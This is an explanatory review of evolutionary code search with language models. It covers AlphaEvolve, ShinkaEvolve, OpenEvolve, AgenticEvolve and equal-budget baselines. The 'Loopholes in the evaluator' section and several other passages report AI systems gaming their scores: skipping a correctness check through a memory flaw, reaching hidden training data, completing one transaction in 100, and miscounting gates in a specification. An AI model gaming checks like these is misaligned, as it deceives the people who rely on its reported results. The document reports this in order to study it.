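Novikov and colleagues consider this sequence of specialized methods crucial to their new records and hard to design by hand. But people sometimes arrange the stages themselves. According to *AdaEvolve* (2026), OpenEvolve fails to converge on a circle-packing problem unless someone stops the run after 100 iterations and restarts it with settings meant for refinement.

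Some of the benefit of staging comes from extra computing time. If ten heuristics in turn each spend 1,000 seconds improving the same construction, it receives 10,000 seconds of work, while a construction that one heuristic builds from scratch receives only 1,000. A fair test would compare the staged result with what one good heuristic produces from scratch in the full 10,000 seconds.

### Does the search only bring out what the model could already write?

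The strongest objection to this account is that the search adds no abilities and only uses a lot of compute to bring out those the model acquired in training. The frozen model writes every edit, so it could have written the final program from the starting prompt, even if only with a very small probability.

The objection is right that the weights limit every step. If the next improvement depends on an idea that the model never proposes, p_i is zero and the search cannot make that improvement, however long it runs. A different prompt may lead the model to propose the idea, but this is not guaranteed. The program behind the 48-multiplication result also fits the objection fairly well, since it mostly combined familiar techniques.

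Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation between the quality of a model's direct answers and its results after evolution. Search adds little when the model can already solve a task without it. In Yang and Shi's experiments, building on earlier proposals added 24 percentage points on average across the seven main tasks, but made almost no difference on two tasks where the model got about 90% or more right without any feedback.

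But the phrase "could have written" is too broad. Software that types random characters could also write any program, given enough time, and nobody would say that it already had the ability. The important measure is how many tries a result takes. In the 15-step example, a model with the same weights has a 1 in 10^30 chance of writing the finished program from the starting prompt and a 1 in 100 chance from a prompt that contains the first 14 improvements.

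We can measure the evaluator's contribution in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Identifying a 1 in 100 event takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so identifying 15 such events takes about 100 bits. In this example, all 100 bits came from testing about 1,500 programs. The model supplied the programs, but its weights did not determine which ones would work.

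Some results also contain information the model could hardly have had. The queue names in Yang and Shi's ticket-sorting task came from the evaluator's corrections. When AlphaEvolve produced a function with 50,000 steps, the language model wrote the method for finding the step heights, and running that method produced the heights.

A model's direct answers also only partly predict how well it will do in a search. Zhang and colleagues found that models with nearly identical direct answers could get very different search results. They measured how often each model improved on the programs in its prompt. Adding this rate to a statistical model that already included the quality of direct answers and the size of the edits raised the share of variation explained from 20% to 37%. The connection is partly true by definition, because a run with more improvements will usually end with a higher score.

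Zhang and colleagues' follow-up experiment is more convincing. They paired models that gave similar direct answers but differed in how often they improved on a parent program. As they gave the weaker improver a larger share of the proposals, results on route planning and bin packing got steadily worse. Improving an existing program is therefore a partly separate skill from writing a good one on the first try. This skill also comes from training, as a defender of the objection could point out, but it produces good programs only if the model has something to improve and the evaluator can recognize the improvements. The experiment also judged direct answers by the best of only 12 tries, so some models may be able to write better programs than it showed.

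## Does the evolution matter, or would repeated sampling do as well?

Novikov and colleagues tested whether the evolution matters in AlphaEvolve by removing one part of the system at a time. They ran these ablations on two tasks, finding matrix multiplication algorithms and arrangements of kissing spheres.

| Part removed | What the system did instead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Put the same starting program in every prompt | Both |
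| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompts | Both |
| Prompt evolution | Used no instructions written by the model | Matrix multiplication |
| Whole-file editing | Changed only the loss function, which measures a recipe's error | Matrix multiplication |
| Strong model | Used one small model for every proposal | Matrix multiplication |

The version without evolution amounts to repeated sampling. Novikov and colleagues ran each version three times and plotted its average score against the compute used. The full system did best on both tasks, and they conclude that every part made a significant difference.

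The curves merge the results for different problem sizes into one score, so they do not show whether repeated sampling would also have found the 48-multiplication recipe or the 593-sphere arrangement. Three runs is also a small sample for such a random process.

A bigger problem is that the ablation removed two parts of AlphaEvolve's evolution at once: building on earlier programs, and keeping a varied population of them instead of only the best. It therefore cannot show whether the population was necessary. Testing a loop that always edits the best program so far would separate the two effects.

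### One parent or a population?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, tested a loop in which each prompt contained the best program so far, and a new program replaced it only if it scored higher. The four test problems were admissible sets, two kinds of online bin packing and the Traveling Salesman Problem.

With GPT-3.5, this loop did better on average after 500 model calls than repeated sampling after 100,000. The comparison is a little unfair to repeated sampling, because it uses the top slice of the sampled programs and not just the best one. But the best programs also improved very little as more were sampled. Stronger models did not help repeated sampling either. After 10,000 samples, the best programs from GPT-4 were on average 4.4% worse than the best known results, and those from the much smaller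 CodeLlama-7B were 4.3% worse.

The researchers then compared the one-parent loop with FunSearch and two other population-based systems, EoH and ReEvo. They ran every test five times with each of seven models, allowing each method 10,000 evaluations per run. No method was best on every problem. EoH did best on the Traveling Salesman Problem, and the one-parent loop was competitive except on bin packing with Weibull-distributed item sizes. Building on earlier programs therefore helped a great deal, but the benefit of keeping a population depended on the problem.

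Yang and Shi's experiments, which include the ticket-sorting task described earlier, separate the value of a parent from the value of good feedback. Each new proposal started either from the original version or from the best one so far. The researchers also varied which mistakes the model saw. A search had only 8 evaluations for written instructions or 12 for programs, and each combination had ten runs per task. These are the average accuracies on held-out examples from the seven main tasks:

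| Feedback | Starting from the original | Starting from the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| First four mistakes | 63.3% | 94.6% |
| Four varied mistakes | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Four random examples, right or wrong | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Summary of all mistakes, with correct answers | 78.9% | 92.8% |

Better feedback helped considerably when every proposal started from the original, but it made no clear difference when the search kept its best version. Using a larger model to write the proposals did not help on the three tasks tested.

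Most of these tasks favoured building on a parent because Yang and Shi hid rules that the model had to collect from feedback. Two public benchmarks show how much hiding information matters. Building on the best version added 16 percentage points when the model had to sort bank customers' questions into categories named only in the feedback. It added only 2 points when the original instructions already listed every category of translation error. None of these searches used a population, so they are evidence for keeping a parent, but not for AlphaEvolve's islands or grid.

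### Simple methods with the same budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system designed to need few samples, with two much simpler methods, repeated sampling and sequential sampling. In sequential sampling, the language model wrote 20 programs at a time, and three programs from each batch went into the next prompt with their scores. These three were chosen at random from the programs that had run successfully, regardless of score. After ten batches, the process started again from scratch.

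Each method had $20 to spend on model calls for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, and all used Gemini 2.5 models and the same basic problem descriptions. Here are five of the results, with AlphaEvolve's for reference:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
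| Sum of radii of 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Peak density of a sum (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Flatness of a sum's density (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they could test many programs at once. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so chance may have decided some of the individual results. The researchers did tune ShinkaEvolve's settings, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

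The way people posed a problem sometimes mattered much more than the search method. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a few coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues allowed more coefficients and rescaled the formula to reduce rounding errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

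The pattern was similar in programming contests on hard optimization problems, where both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks after 50 programs each. But in ten machine learning contests from the website Kaggle, repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, only twice, while sequential sampling did so six times. Programs for these contests almost never ran on the first try, so in both simple methods Gideoni and colleagues had to let the model read error messages and fix its code.

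Noise can also hide differences between methods. In another test, the searches looked for ways to combine several model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The winning designs were more than ten percentage points less accurate on new questions. On those questions, they all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had tested each design on only 30 questions, three times each, so luck partly determined which designs won.

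### The winner can change with the budget

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied how the budget affects such comparisons. They tested three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, on five tasks with GPT-5 mini. They ran each system 40 separate times per task, with 200 proposals per run. They then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of runs or proposals.

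One task was to plan cheap ways of sending data to several places in the cloud. The ranking of the three systems changed completely between one run and 40:

| System | Expected score, one run | Best score, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

AdaEvolve is the better choice for 200 proposals, while EvoX might be better for 8,000. The right-hand column is less reliable than it looks because it shows only the best run from each set of 40, and another 40 runs might produce a different order.

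The best way to divide a budget also varied. With about 800 proposals for a program that assigns language models to servers, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Many short runs, each from a fresh start, are a compromise between evolution and repeated sampling.

More runs can also find flaws in the evaluator. On a task about scheduling database transactions quickly, AdaEvolve won by a factor of more than four because its best program completed only one of every 100 transactions and skipped the rest. Only 2 of its 40 runs found this trick. OpenEvolve's best program also skipped some transactions. EvoX finished last in the official ranking, although its best program was the only one of the three that completed every transaction.

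Oved and colleagues plotted repeated sampling only as a reference, so their study does not establish when evolution is worth using. It does show that comparing methods on one run at one budget can lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better.

### Few developers make the comparison

Yang and Shi audited 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. They found that none had been compared on an equal budget with random search, or with a search that always restarts from the original. None of the systems' reports included how much results varied between repeated searches on a test set kept sealed until the end. The systems may still work well, but their published results cannot show how much of the improvement comes from evolution.

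Some newer work makes fairer comparisons. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) gave five recommendation methods, including AlphaEvolve, an hour of GPU time each and counted failed jobs against the limit. The paper's own method improved ranking quality by 8.7% over Self-EvolveRec, another evolutionary system. But the test covered only one model, one dataset and one random seed, let the methods use different numbers of tokens, and did not include plain repeated sampling.

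*ExpEvolve* (2026) compares its method with Gideoni and colleagues' sequential sampling and counts every evaluated program toward its limit, including failures. However, the limit excludes the extra model calls ExpEvolve makes to propose and judge ideas. ExpEvolve may therefore use more compute than sequential sampling for the same number of programs.

### Circle packing, from AlphaEvolve to a $28 script

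Circle packing has become a common test because it is easy to state and quick to check. The usual version, described earlier, is to fit 26 circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. A 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 gives 2.5, and adding a small 26th circle in one of the gaps raises the total to 2.541. Better arrangements use circles of many sizes.

| Method | Budget | Sum of radii |
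|---|---|---|
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | – | 2.6340 |
| AlphaEvolve | unpublished | 2.6359 |
| ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 2.6360 |
| Sequential sampling | $20 | 2.6359 |
| Repeated sampling | $20 | 2.632 |
| EvoX, one run (expected) | 200 proposals | 2.614 |
| EvoX, best of 40 runs | 8,000 proposals | 2.6360 |
| OpenEvolve, one run (expected) | 200 proposals | 2.547 |
| OpenEvolve, best of 40 runs | 8,000 proposals | 2.623 |

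The last four rows come from Oved and colleagues, who used a different model from Gideoni and colleagues, so the table is not a fair ranking of the methods. Still, several very different methods reached almost the same score, and even repeated sampling came within 0.2% of the best.

The prompt made a clear difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt gives the best known score and suggests useful optimization tools and places to put the circles. Gideoni and colleagues reached ShinkaEvolve's published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the task. The same hints made both simple methods worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct that system's usual mistakes. In an earlier experiment, repeated sampling reached the same result as ShinkaEvolve with 1,000 samples after the researchers gave it an exact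 routine for computing the largest possible radii.

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reduces the method to a single script of about 400 lines. The script keeps one program, prompts Claude Fable 5.1 for a complete replacement, and accepts the replacement only if the total score rises. The prompt lists the last 12 ideas and their results. In one night on a home computer, the script improved the records for ten sizes between 101 and 114 circles by 2.4% to 5.4%. The model calls cost $27.72, and Packomania, the website that keeps the records, accepted all ten.

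The result is weaker evidence for evolution than the headline suggests. The starting program, a standard numerical method, broke all ten records before the first paid model call and accounted for about three quarters of the final improvement over the old records. The first five rounds cost $4.96 and supplied nearly all of the rest. Spending another $22.76 raised the combined total by only about 0.02.

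The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101. Adding a tiny circle in a gap in the record arrangement of 101 would have beaten it. The same trick would have beaten the records for 103, 105 and 106. On the two smaller sizes Sander tried, 26 and 32 circles, the script only matched or nearly matched the existing records.

### Does it help to work like a scientist?

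A search can also try to learn from each experiment. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that repeatedly states a hypothesis, predicts a score, changes the program, runs it and explains any difference between the prediction and the result. If progress stops, a second agent suggests a new way to look at the problem. The task was to write a program that finds motifs, short patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach.

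The agent produced a program that scored 0.842, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Smith then publicly registered a plan to test whether the scientific procedure had caused this success, and carried it out. Smith ran ten versions of the loop, most of them with parts of the procedure removed, ten times each, with 15 evaluated rounds per run, and compared them with the best of 15 attempts each made from scratch.

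| Method | Average best score after 15 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 |
| Loop without the procedure | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 fresh attempts | 0.846 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 |

Seven of the ten loops did not beat fresh attempts, which used the same simple prompt as the loop without the procedure. The full procedure did worse than fresh attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The actual score fell within the procedure's predicted range only about half the time, and that rate did not improve during a run.

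The minimal loop gave the model only the problem, the evaluator's interface, the starting program and its own last attempt. It clearly beat fresh attempts on the score used in the search, but this advantage disappeared on 53 held-out datasets, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best fresh attempt 0.876. Smith chose both programs by their held-out scores, so the comparison shows the best each method produced. A user choosing by search score would probably have missed the best fresh attempt, which had only a middling score during the search.

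OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve reached similar held-out scores of about 0.85 to 0.86. A variant of CodeEvolve produced the best program in the study, at 0.882, but further runs did not reproduce this result. Smith concludes that the language model mostly samples and recombines what it learned in training. That conclusion fits this task, but each "fresh attempt" was an agent session of about a million tokens, far more work than a single reply in ordinary repeated sampling.

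### What might short tests miss?

One could object that $20 or 15 attempts is too little for these tests. FunSearch did much worse when it reused its starting prompt, and the run Davis described used most of its model calls on the last 75 vectors. A short test ends before a search can make such late discoveries.

Gideoni and colleagues think their findings also hold for much larger budgets. They cite Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment searching for proofs of open mathematical statements and found that a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve. This evidence is useful but limited, because the loop builds on earlier attempts, unlike repeated sampling, and hundreds of dollars is still a modest budget for a large laboratory.

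Harder problems may also separate the methods more clearly. For the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, far more than the 438 that both simple methods reached. But ShinkaEvolve, which also keeps a population, found the fewest, 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so its lead does not show that keeping a population helped.

The most convincing reply comes from tasks where improvements must build on one another, as in the 15-step example earlier. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested this with programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between different kinds of traffic. Every method had ten runs of 64 proposals, with the same model, evaluator and task description. Repeated sampling gained little after its first few proposals, while the evolutionary searches kept improving. These searches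 started from either 16 programs or an existing one and then made 12 rounds of four mutations, so a small budget was enough to show a benefit.

### Which tasks need what?

Some tasks seem to need neither a population nor a parent. On the uncertainty inequality, every method reached the same value, and only a better formulation of the problem improved it. Building on earlier versions also adds little when the model can already solve the task from its instructions. Repeated sampling is a sensible first choice for these tasks because it is simple and easy to run in parallel.

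For other tasks, success depends mostly on a good starting point. The large circle packings are the clearest case, because an ordinary solver broke the records before evolution began. When the model must discover rules one by one, as in ticket sorting, the useful starting point is the best version so far, and a loop with one parent can be enough. The network programs also benefited from building on earlier attempts, but that test did not compare one parent with a population.

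The evidence that any task needs a population is weaker. Among the equal-budget tests, bin packing with Weibull sizes is the best candidate, because the one-parent loop fell behind there. FunSearch's test of its islands also favoured a population, but it is weak evidence because it had only five runs per version. Trying a one-parent loop first takes little effort and shows whether a population is worth adding.

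## When does the search stall, and what restarts it?

Published progress curves usually rise steeply at first and then flatten. The clearest figures come from tests of *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) on packing 26 circles into a square. TurboEvolve builds on OpenEvolve, but the language model writes several programs in each reply. The paper compares fixed numbers of programs per reply with a number that changes during the search. The table shows how many programs each version needed to reach a given sum of radii.

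| Sum of radii | Changing number | Three per reply | Seven per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.63 | 107 | 229 | 357 |
| 2.635 | 212 | 369 | 567 |
| 2.6359 | 212 | 369 | 665 |

After 800 programs, all three versions averaged a score of about 2.63598. In the fastest version, the last 588 programs raised the score by less than 0.0001. That version passed 2.635 and 2.6359 at the same point, so its progress came in jumps.

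Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe a similar curve for 150 programs on the same problem. Gains came quickly at first, then more slowly as the programs adopted more sophisticated methods, and finally as small refinements. The FunSearch run described earlier slowed in much the same way.

The fitness-level bound shows that rarer improvements take longer to find, so some slowing is normal. But a search can also get stuck for reasons that more calls to the same model may not fix.

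### Why searches get stuck

The search can stall when the programs in the database become too similar. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues found that a search that always edited the best program improved quickly but soon leveled off, while one that also used weaker programs kept improving. In ten programming contests, their system, ShinkaEvolve, started from strong programs by another AI agent and raised those programs' scores by about 2.3% on average in 50 rounds. The new programs mostly used algorithms similar to the original ones, even though the best human entries showed that much higher scores were possible in many of the contests.

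The model may also keep proposing the same familiar methods. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) found in *ImprovEvolve* that models asked to write a complete optimizer tend to use standard routines such as L-BFGS-B, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. This works well on smooth problems, but packing problems have many poor arrangements that no small adjustment can improve, and a tiny movement can make two shapes overlap.

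A score can also fail to show that a program is nearly right. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, give an example in which several systems tried to recover a formula for population growth from data. The correct formula was

growth rate = P(a + bP + c sin ωt),

where P is the population and t is time. The language model proposed the form of the equation, and the evaluator fitted the constants a, b, c and ω. If a program left ω for the evaluator to fit, the fitting routine settled on the wrong value. The correct form then had an error of 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. The score gave the search little reason to keep working on it.

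Sometimes a search stops because there is nothing left to find. In the same set of experiments, AgenticEvolve found formulas that fitted the data almost perfectly, and 33 of its 36 islands stopped after 2 to 21 scored attempts out of a possible 333. Few problems give such a clear sign that the search is finished. Several systems have ended at about 2.63598 for the 26 circles, which suggests that this may be the maximum but doesn't prove it.

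### Loopholes in the evaluator

A flaw in the evaluator can halt real progress while the score is still rising. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when AlphaEvolve exploited differences between a mathematical condition and the computer's test of it. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a simple evaluator checks it only at certain points. For example, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them, so a test that checks only whole numbers would wrongly accept it. Testing more points makes such errors less likely, and a proof that the function stays positive rules them out.

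Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models. An invalid program with a high score can do lasting damage to the search, because later prompts build on it and valid programs may be unable to beat its score.

The AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, used language models and evolution to write faster kernels for Nvidia chips. In February 2025, Sakana announced that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Outside users soon found that some of the most impressive kernels did not work correctly. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

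Error messages can create loopholes too. In an early test by Peng and colleagues, an error message contained a file path, and a program used it to find the training data. The researchers then limited the messages to the error's type and location. Agents still tried to reach hidden data in later runs, but an audit found no successful attempts. Shorter messages make cheating harder, but they also give the model less information for fixing genuine errors.

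### More varied programs

ShinkaEvolve tries to avoid plateaus partly by choosing parents that it has not already used many times. It gives each program the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(F − m))) × 1/(1 + N),

where F is the program's score, m is the median score on its island and N is the number of children it already has. A larger λ favours high scores more strongly. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for a strong program with eight children and 0.5 for an average program with none. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so the search is five times as likely to choose the average program.

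ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-copies before testing them. A separate model turns each program into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the system compares these lists. If a new program's similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference matters. Lange and colleagues report that rejecting near-copies helped greatly on circle packing, but that the language model's judgment added little to the numerical comparison.

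ShinkaEvolve can also draw on several frozen models and call the most successful ones more often. If a model's edit improves the score by g over the better of the parent and the starting program, the model gets a credit of e^g − 1; otherwise it gets zero. One gain of 2 earns 6.4, while two gains of 1 earn a total of 3.4, so the rule favours models that occasionally make a large improvement. The benefit is uncertain, because Lange and colleagues call the advantage over choosing models equally often "slight" in one place and significant in another.

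TurboEvolve seeks variety by asking the model for several programs in a single reply. It starts with five and reviews the number after every three calls on an island. If none of those calls put a new program into the grid, it asks for two more per reply, up to a maximum of seven. If all three did, it asks for two fewer. Yang and colleagues found that this adjustment sped up the search on circle packing but did not improve the final score.

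Asking for several programs at once also saves money, since the model processes the long prompt only once. Across eight tasks and two models, TurboEvolve cost 71% less than OpenEvolve on average for the same number of programs. It ended with a better score in 13 of the 16 comparisons.

The researchers tested whether joint replies had a benefit beyond lower cost by comparing them with separate calls from the same prompt. On the uncertainty inequality, where a lower score is better, joint replies averaged 0.3306 and separate calls 0.3474, with about 800 programs per run. One likely reason is that the model can avoid repeating programs it has already written in the same reply, which it cannot do across separate calls. The comparison covered only one task and one model.

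TurboEvolve can also start from programs found in earlier runs. It sorts them into groups of similar code and gives each island one group, plus a few of the best programs from other groups. When the researchers removed the best 20% of the earlier programs, this worked better than distributing the rest at random. With those programs included, the search began so close to its final score that the distribution made little difference.

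### An improvement step instead of a complete optimizer

ImprovEvolve gives the language model a more limited task. The model writes three functions: one creates a starting arrangement, another improves an arrangement, and the third disturbs it by a chosen amount. Ordinary software then combines them:

1. Create several starting arrangements, improve each one and keep the best.
2. Disturb the current arrangement and improve the result.
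3. Keep the new arrangement unless it is worse.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller disturbances, then start again with large ones.

This method, called basin hopping, dates from the 1990s. Large disturbances help the search leave a dead end, and small ones help it refine a good arrangement. The language model does not have to invent the overall procedure.

Kravatskiy and colleagues compared ImprovEvolve with GigaEvo, the open system it builds on, using the same evolutionary settings and time limits for both. GigaEvo evolved complete optimizers.

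| Problem | AlphaEvolve | GigaEvo | ImprovEvolve | ImprovEvolve with human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones (lower is better) | 3.9301 | 3.9296 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
| Flatness of a sum's density (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9478 | 0.9512 | 0.9626 |

ImprovEvolve beat both systems on the hexagon problem, but commercial optimization software had already reached 3.9249 without a language model. The record for the flatness problem required both human help and AlphaEvolve's earlier solution as a starting point.

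Separating the functions also made the program easier to reuse. The program evolved for 11 hexagons set new records for 12, 15 and 16, while GigaEvo's best program produced overlapping hexagons when the researchers tried it on 12.

### Human hints and newer models

A person can often restart a search by changing a detail the model has not changed. In the hexagon program, an expert replaced the L-BFGS-B routine with one better suited to strict constraints and loosened some of the limits. For 23 hexagons, this reduced the outer side length from 5.4848 to 5.4000, below the previous best of about 5.413.

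Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. In the Nikodym experiment described earlier, AlphaEvolve's results improved after the prompt included a hint that a better construction existed. In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave it hints from a paper with a complicated construction. After a few hundred iterations, AlphaEvolve reproduced the construction and slightly improved it for small primes. They also found that AlphaEvolve tends to keep the main idea of any advice, so a poor hint could hold a search back.

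Showing AlphaEvolve less information can improve its results. When the researchers wanted a formula that worked for every size, they did better by showing it only its earlier solutions for small sizes.

A newer frozen model may also help, but the results are mixed. Yang and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, using the same number of programs for both. The newer model did better on four of the eight tasks and worse on four. With TurboEvolve, it did better on five and worse on three. Every run started from scratch, so the experiment does not show whether a newer model could restart a stalled search. Some systems instead train the model during the search, so it is no longer frozen.

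### An agent that runs its own experiments

In the usual loop, the model learns how a program behaves only after the evaluator has scored it. AgenticEvolve, introduced in October 2026, lets the model run its own tests first. A language model agent runs each island and keeps one conversation going throughout the search. It can write and run up to ten test scripts before submitting a program for scoring. The system still keeps a grid of the best programs of each kind and shows each agent some of the best programs from neighbouring islands.

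One agent, for example, began its first attempt at online bin packing with the best-fit rule, as FunSearch had. It generated 400 deliveries to measure where the rule wasted space, and found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste from each level of remaining capacity, turned the estimates into a placement rule, and adjusted the rule on deliveries it had generated. On the hidden test, the excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins fell from 6.55% to 5.39%.

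Peng and colleagues compared AgenticEvolve with OpenEvolve and with a version of AgenticEvolve whose agents could not run experiments. They ran each system five times with each of three inexpensive models. These are the average results on the hidden bin-packing test, where lower is better:

| Model | OpenEvolve | AgenticEvolve without experiments | AgenticEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.74% | 5.54% | 3.42% |
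| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5.54% | 6.30% | 4.46% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 6.13% | 5.98% | 3.70% |

AgenticEvolve submitted 90 programs per run and OpenEvolve up to 180. On the 120-item benchmark that FunSearch also used, AgenticEvolve averaged 2.9% to 4.1%, depending on the model, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule. It also did best with all three models on a factory scheduling task. In five of the six combinations of task and model, it matched OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 scored programs.

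Most of the improvement seems to come from the experiments, because the version without them did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve. The agents also used experiments to solve the population formula. They tried many values of ω, fitted the other constants for each, and put the best value directly into the program. Two of the three islands found the exact formula on their first scored attempt. Without experiments, the search needed 107 attempts on one island.

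However, experiments cost money. With DeepSeek, a bin-packing run cost $1.08 for AgenticEvolve and $3.06 for OpenEvolve, which wrote much longer chains of reasoning. With GLM, AgenticEvolve cost $4.48 and OpenEvolve $0.69, and the two performed about equally well at equal spending. The count of scored programs also excludes the agents' own tests. AgenticEvolve therefore has the clearest advantage when the official evaluation is slow or expensive but the agent can build a cheap substitute.

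### Do agent teams still need a population?

An agent that can read old programs, choose one to work on and test its ideas already does much of what the evolutionary loop used to do. Peng and colleagues leave open how much of the population, grid and islands such an agent still needs. In 169 of the 215 cases where an agent submitted a program after reading one from another island, the new program beat the best on the agent's own island. But the researchers did not run the system with sharing turned off, so the agents might have made similar progress without it.

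Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went further in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*. They gave teams of Gemini 4 agents a problem without prescribing a search loop or a way to organize each team. Some researchers used a single agent, while others set up teams with separate agents for different parts of the program.

Most of these quantum programs were too large for the evaluator to simulate on an ordinary computer, so the agents had to prove that each program was correct and how many resources it would use. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For the circuits, resource use was measured as the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, multiplied by the number of T gates, a particularly resource-intensive operation.

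The agents reduced this cost by a factor of 11.8 for a fusion simulation, 8.2 for a simulation of a light-driven chemical reaction and 2.5 for one of an enzyme that breaks down medicines. In the fusion program, most of the gain came from describing the electrons on a grid in space. At most two electrons can occupy each grid point, so the program no longer had to account for the strong interactions in many impossible arrangements. It needed 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step used 1.42 times as many T gates.

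For a program that calculates arcsines, the agents reduced resource use by a factor of more than 290. Nearly all of the gain came from circuits that ordinary computers could test in seconds. Proofs then let the agents use other kinds of operation, which reduced resource use by another 11%. Fast numerical tests therefore remain useful even for agents that can write proofs.

The teams shared a wiki that stored the best proved solution to each problem, reusable pieces of proof and notes on failed ideas. They discussed unproved ideas at scheduled online conferences. In the chemical simulation, the lead passed from one team to another eight times after the first team's initial run, and the final program combined techniques from three teams. One team proposed the largest single improvement, a 34% cut in cost, at a conference, and another team refined and proved it.

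Shirobokov and colleagues traced the source of the ideas behind each improvement. On average across the three scientific simulations, ideas from within a team accounted for 61% of the cost reduction, ideas from conferences for 24%, and ideas from the wiki or shared proofs for 15%. The share from other teams ranged from 13% for the fusion simulation to 63% for the enzyme, so the value of sharing seems to depend heavily on the problem.

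Even with the proofs checked, some agents exploited how the specification counted a type of gate to lower the reported cost without improving the program. Researchers and agents had to correct the specification, just as the user of an evolutionary system has to correct a faulty evaluator.

General agent teams can therefore do this work without a fixed rule for choosing parents or a grid of programs. They still used the wiki as a shared store of good solutions, and the separate teams could preserve different approaches much as islands do. Google has also continued to use AlphaEvolve. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that it had suggested quantum circuits for the Willow processor with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimized ones. A direct comparison would give AlphaEvolve, one agent team and several cooperating teams the same problem and budget, but the quantum study compared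 its results only with published methods.

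## What does updating the weights during the search add?

A frozen model can only do better as a search goes on if its prompts get better. Some systems also train the model during the search on the programs it has just written. The evaluator already scores every program, so the scores can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

### From a score to a weight update

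Suppose the model writes four programs from the same prompt, and they score 1, 8, 9 and 10. The average is 7, so the programs have advantages of −6, +1, +2 and +3. A weight update makes programs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η × average of A_i ∇ log M(p_i | c_t, θ_t).

Here A_i is the advantage of program p_i, c_t is the prompt, θ_t are the weights in round t, and η is a small step size. The term ∇ log M(p_i | c_t, θ_t) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of p_i fastest.

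A prompt affects only the reply to it and has room for only a few earlier programs. A typical run of TTT-Discover, the last of the three systems described below, produces about 410 million tokens, but its model can handle only 32,768 at a time. Training on earlier attempts stores some of their information in the weights, which affect every later reply. In the fitness-level bound, this could raise p_i, the chance of finding the next improvement.

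### EvoTune: learning from pairs

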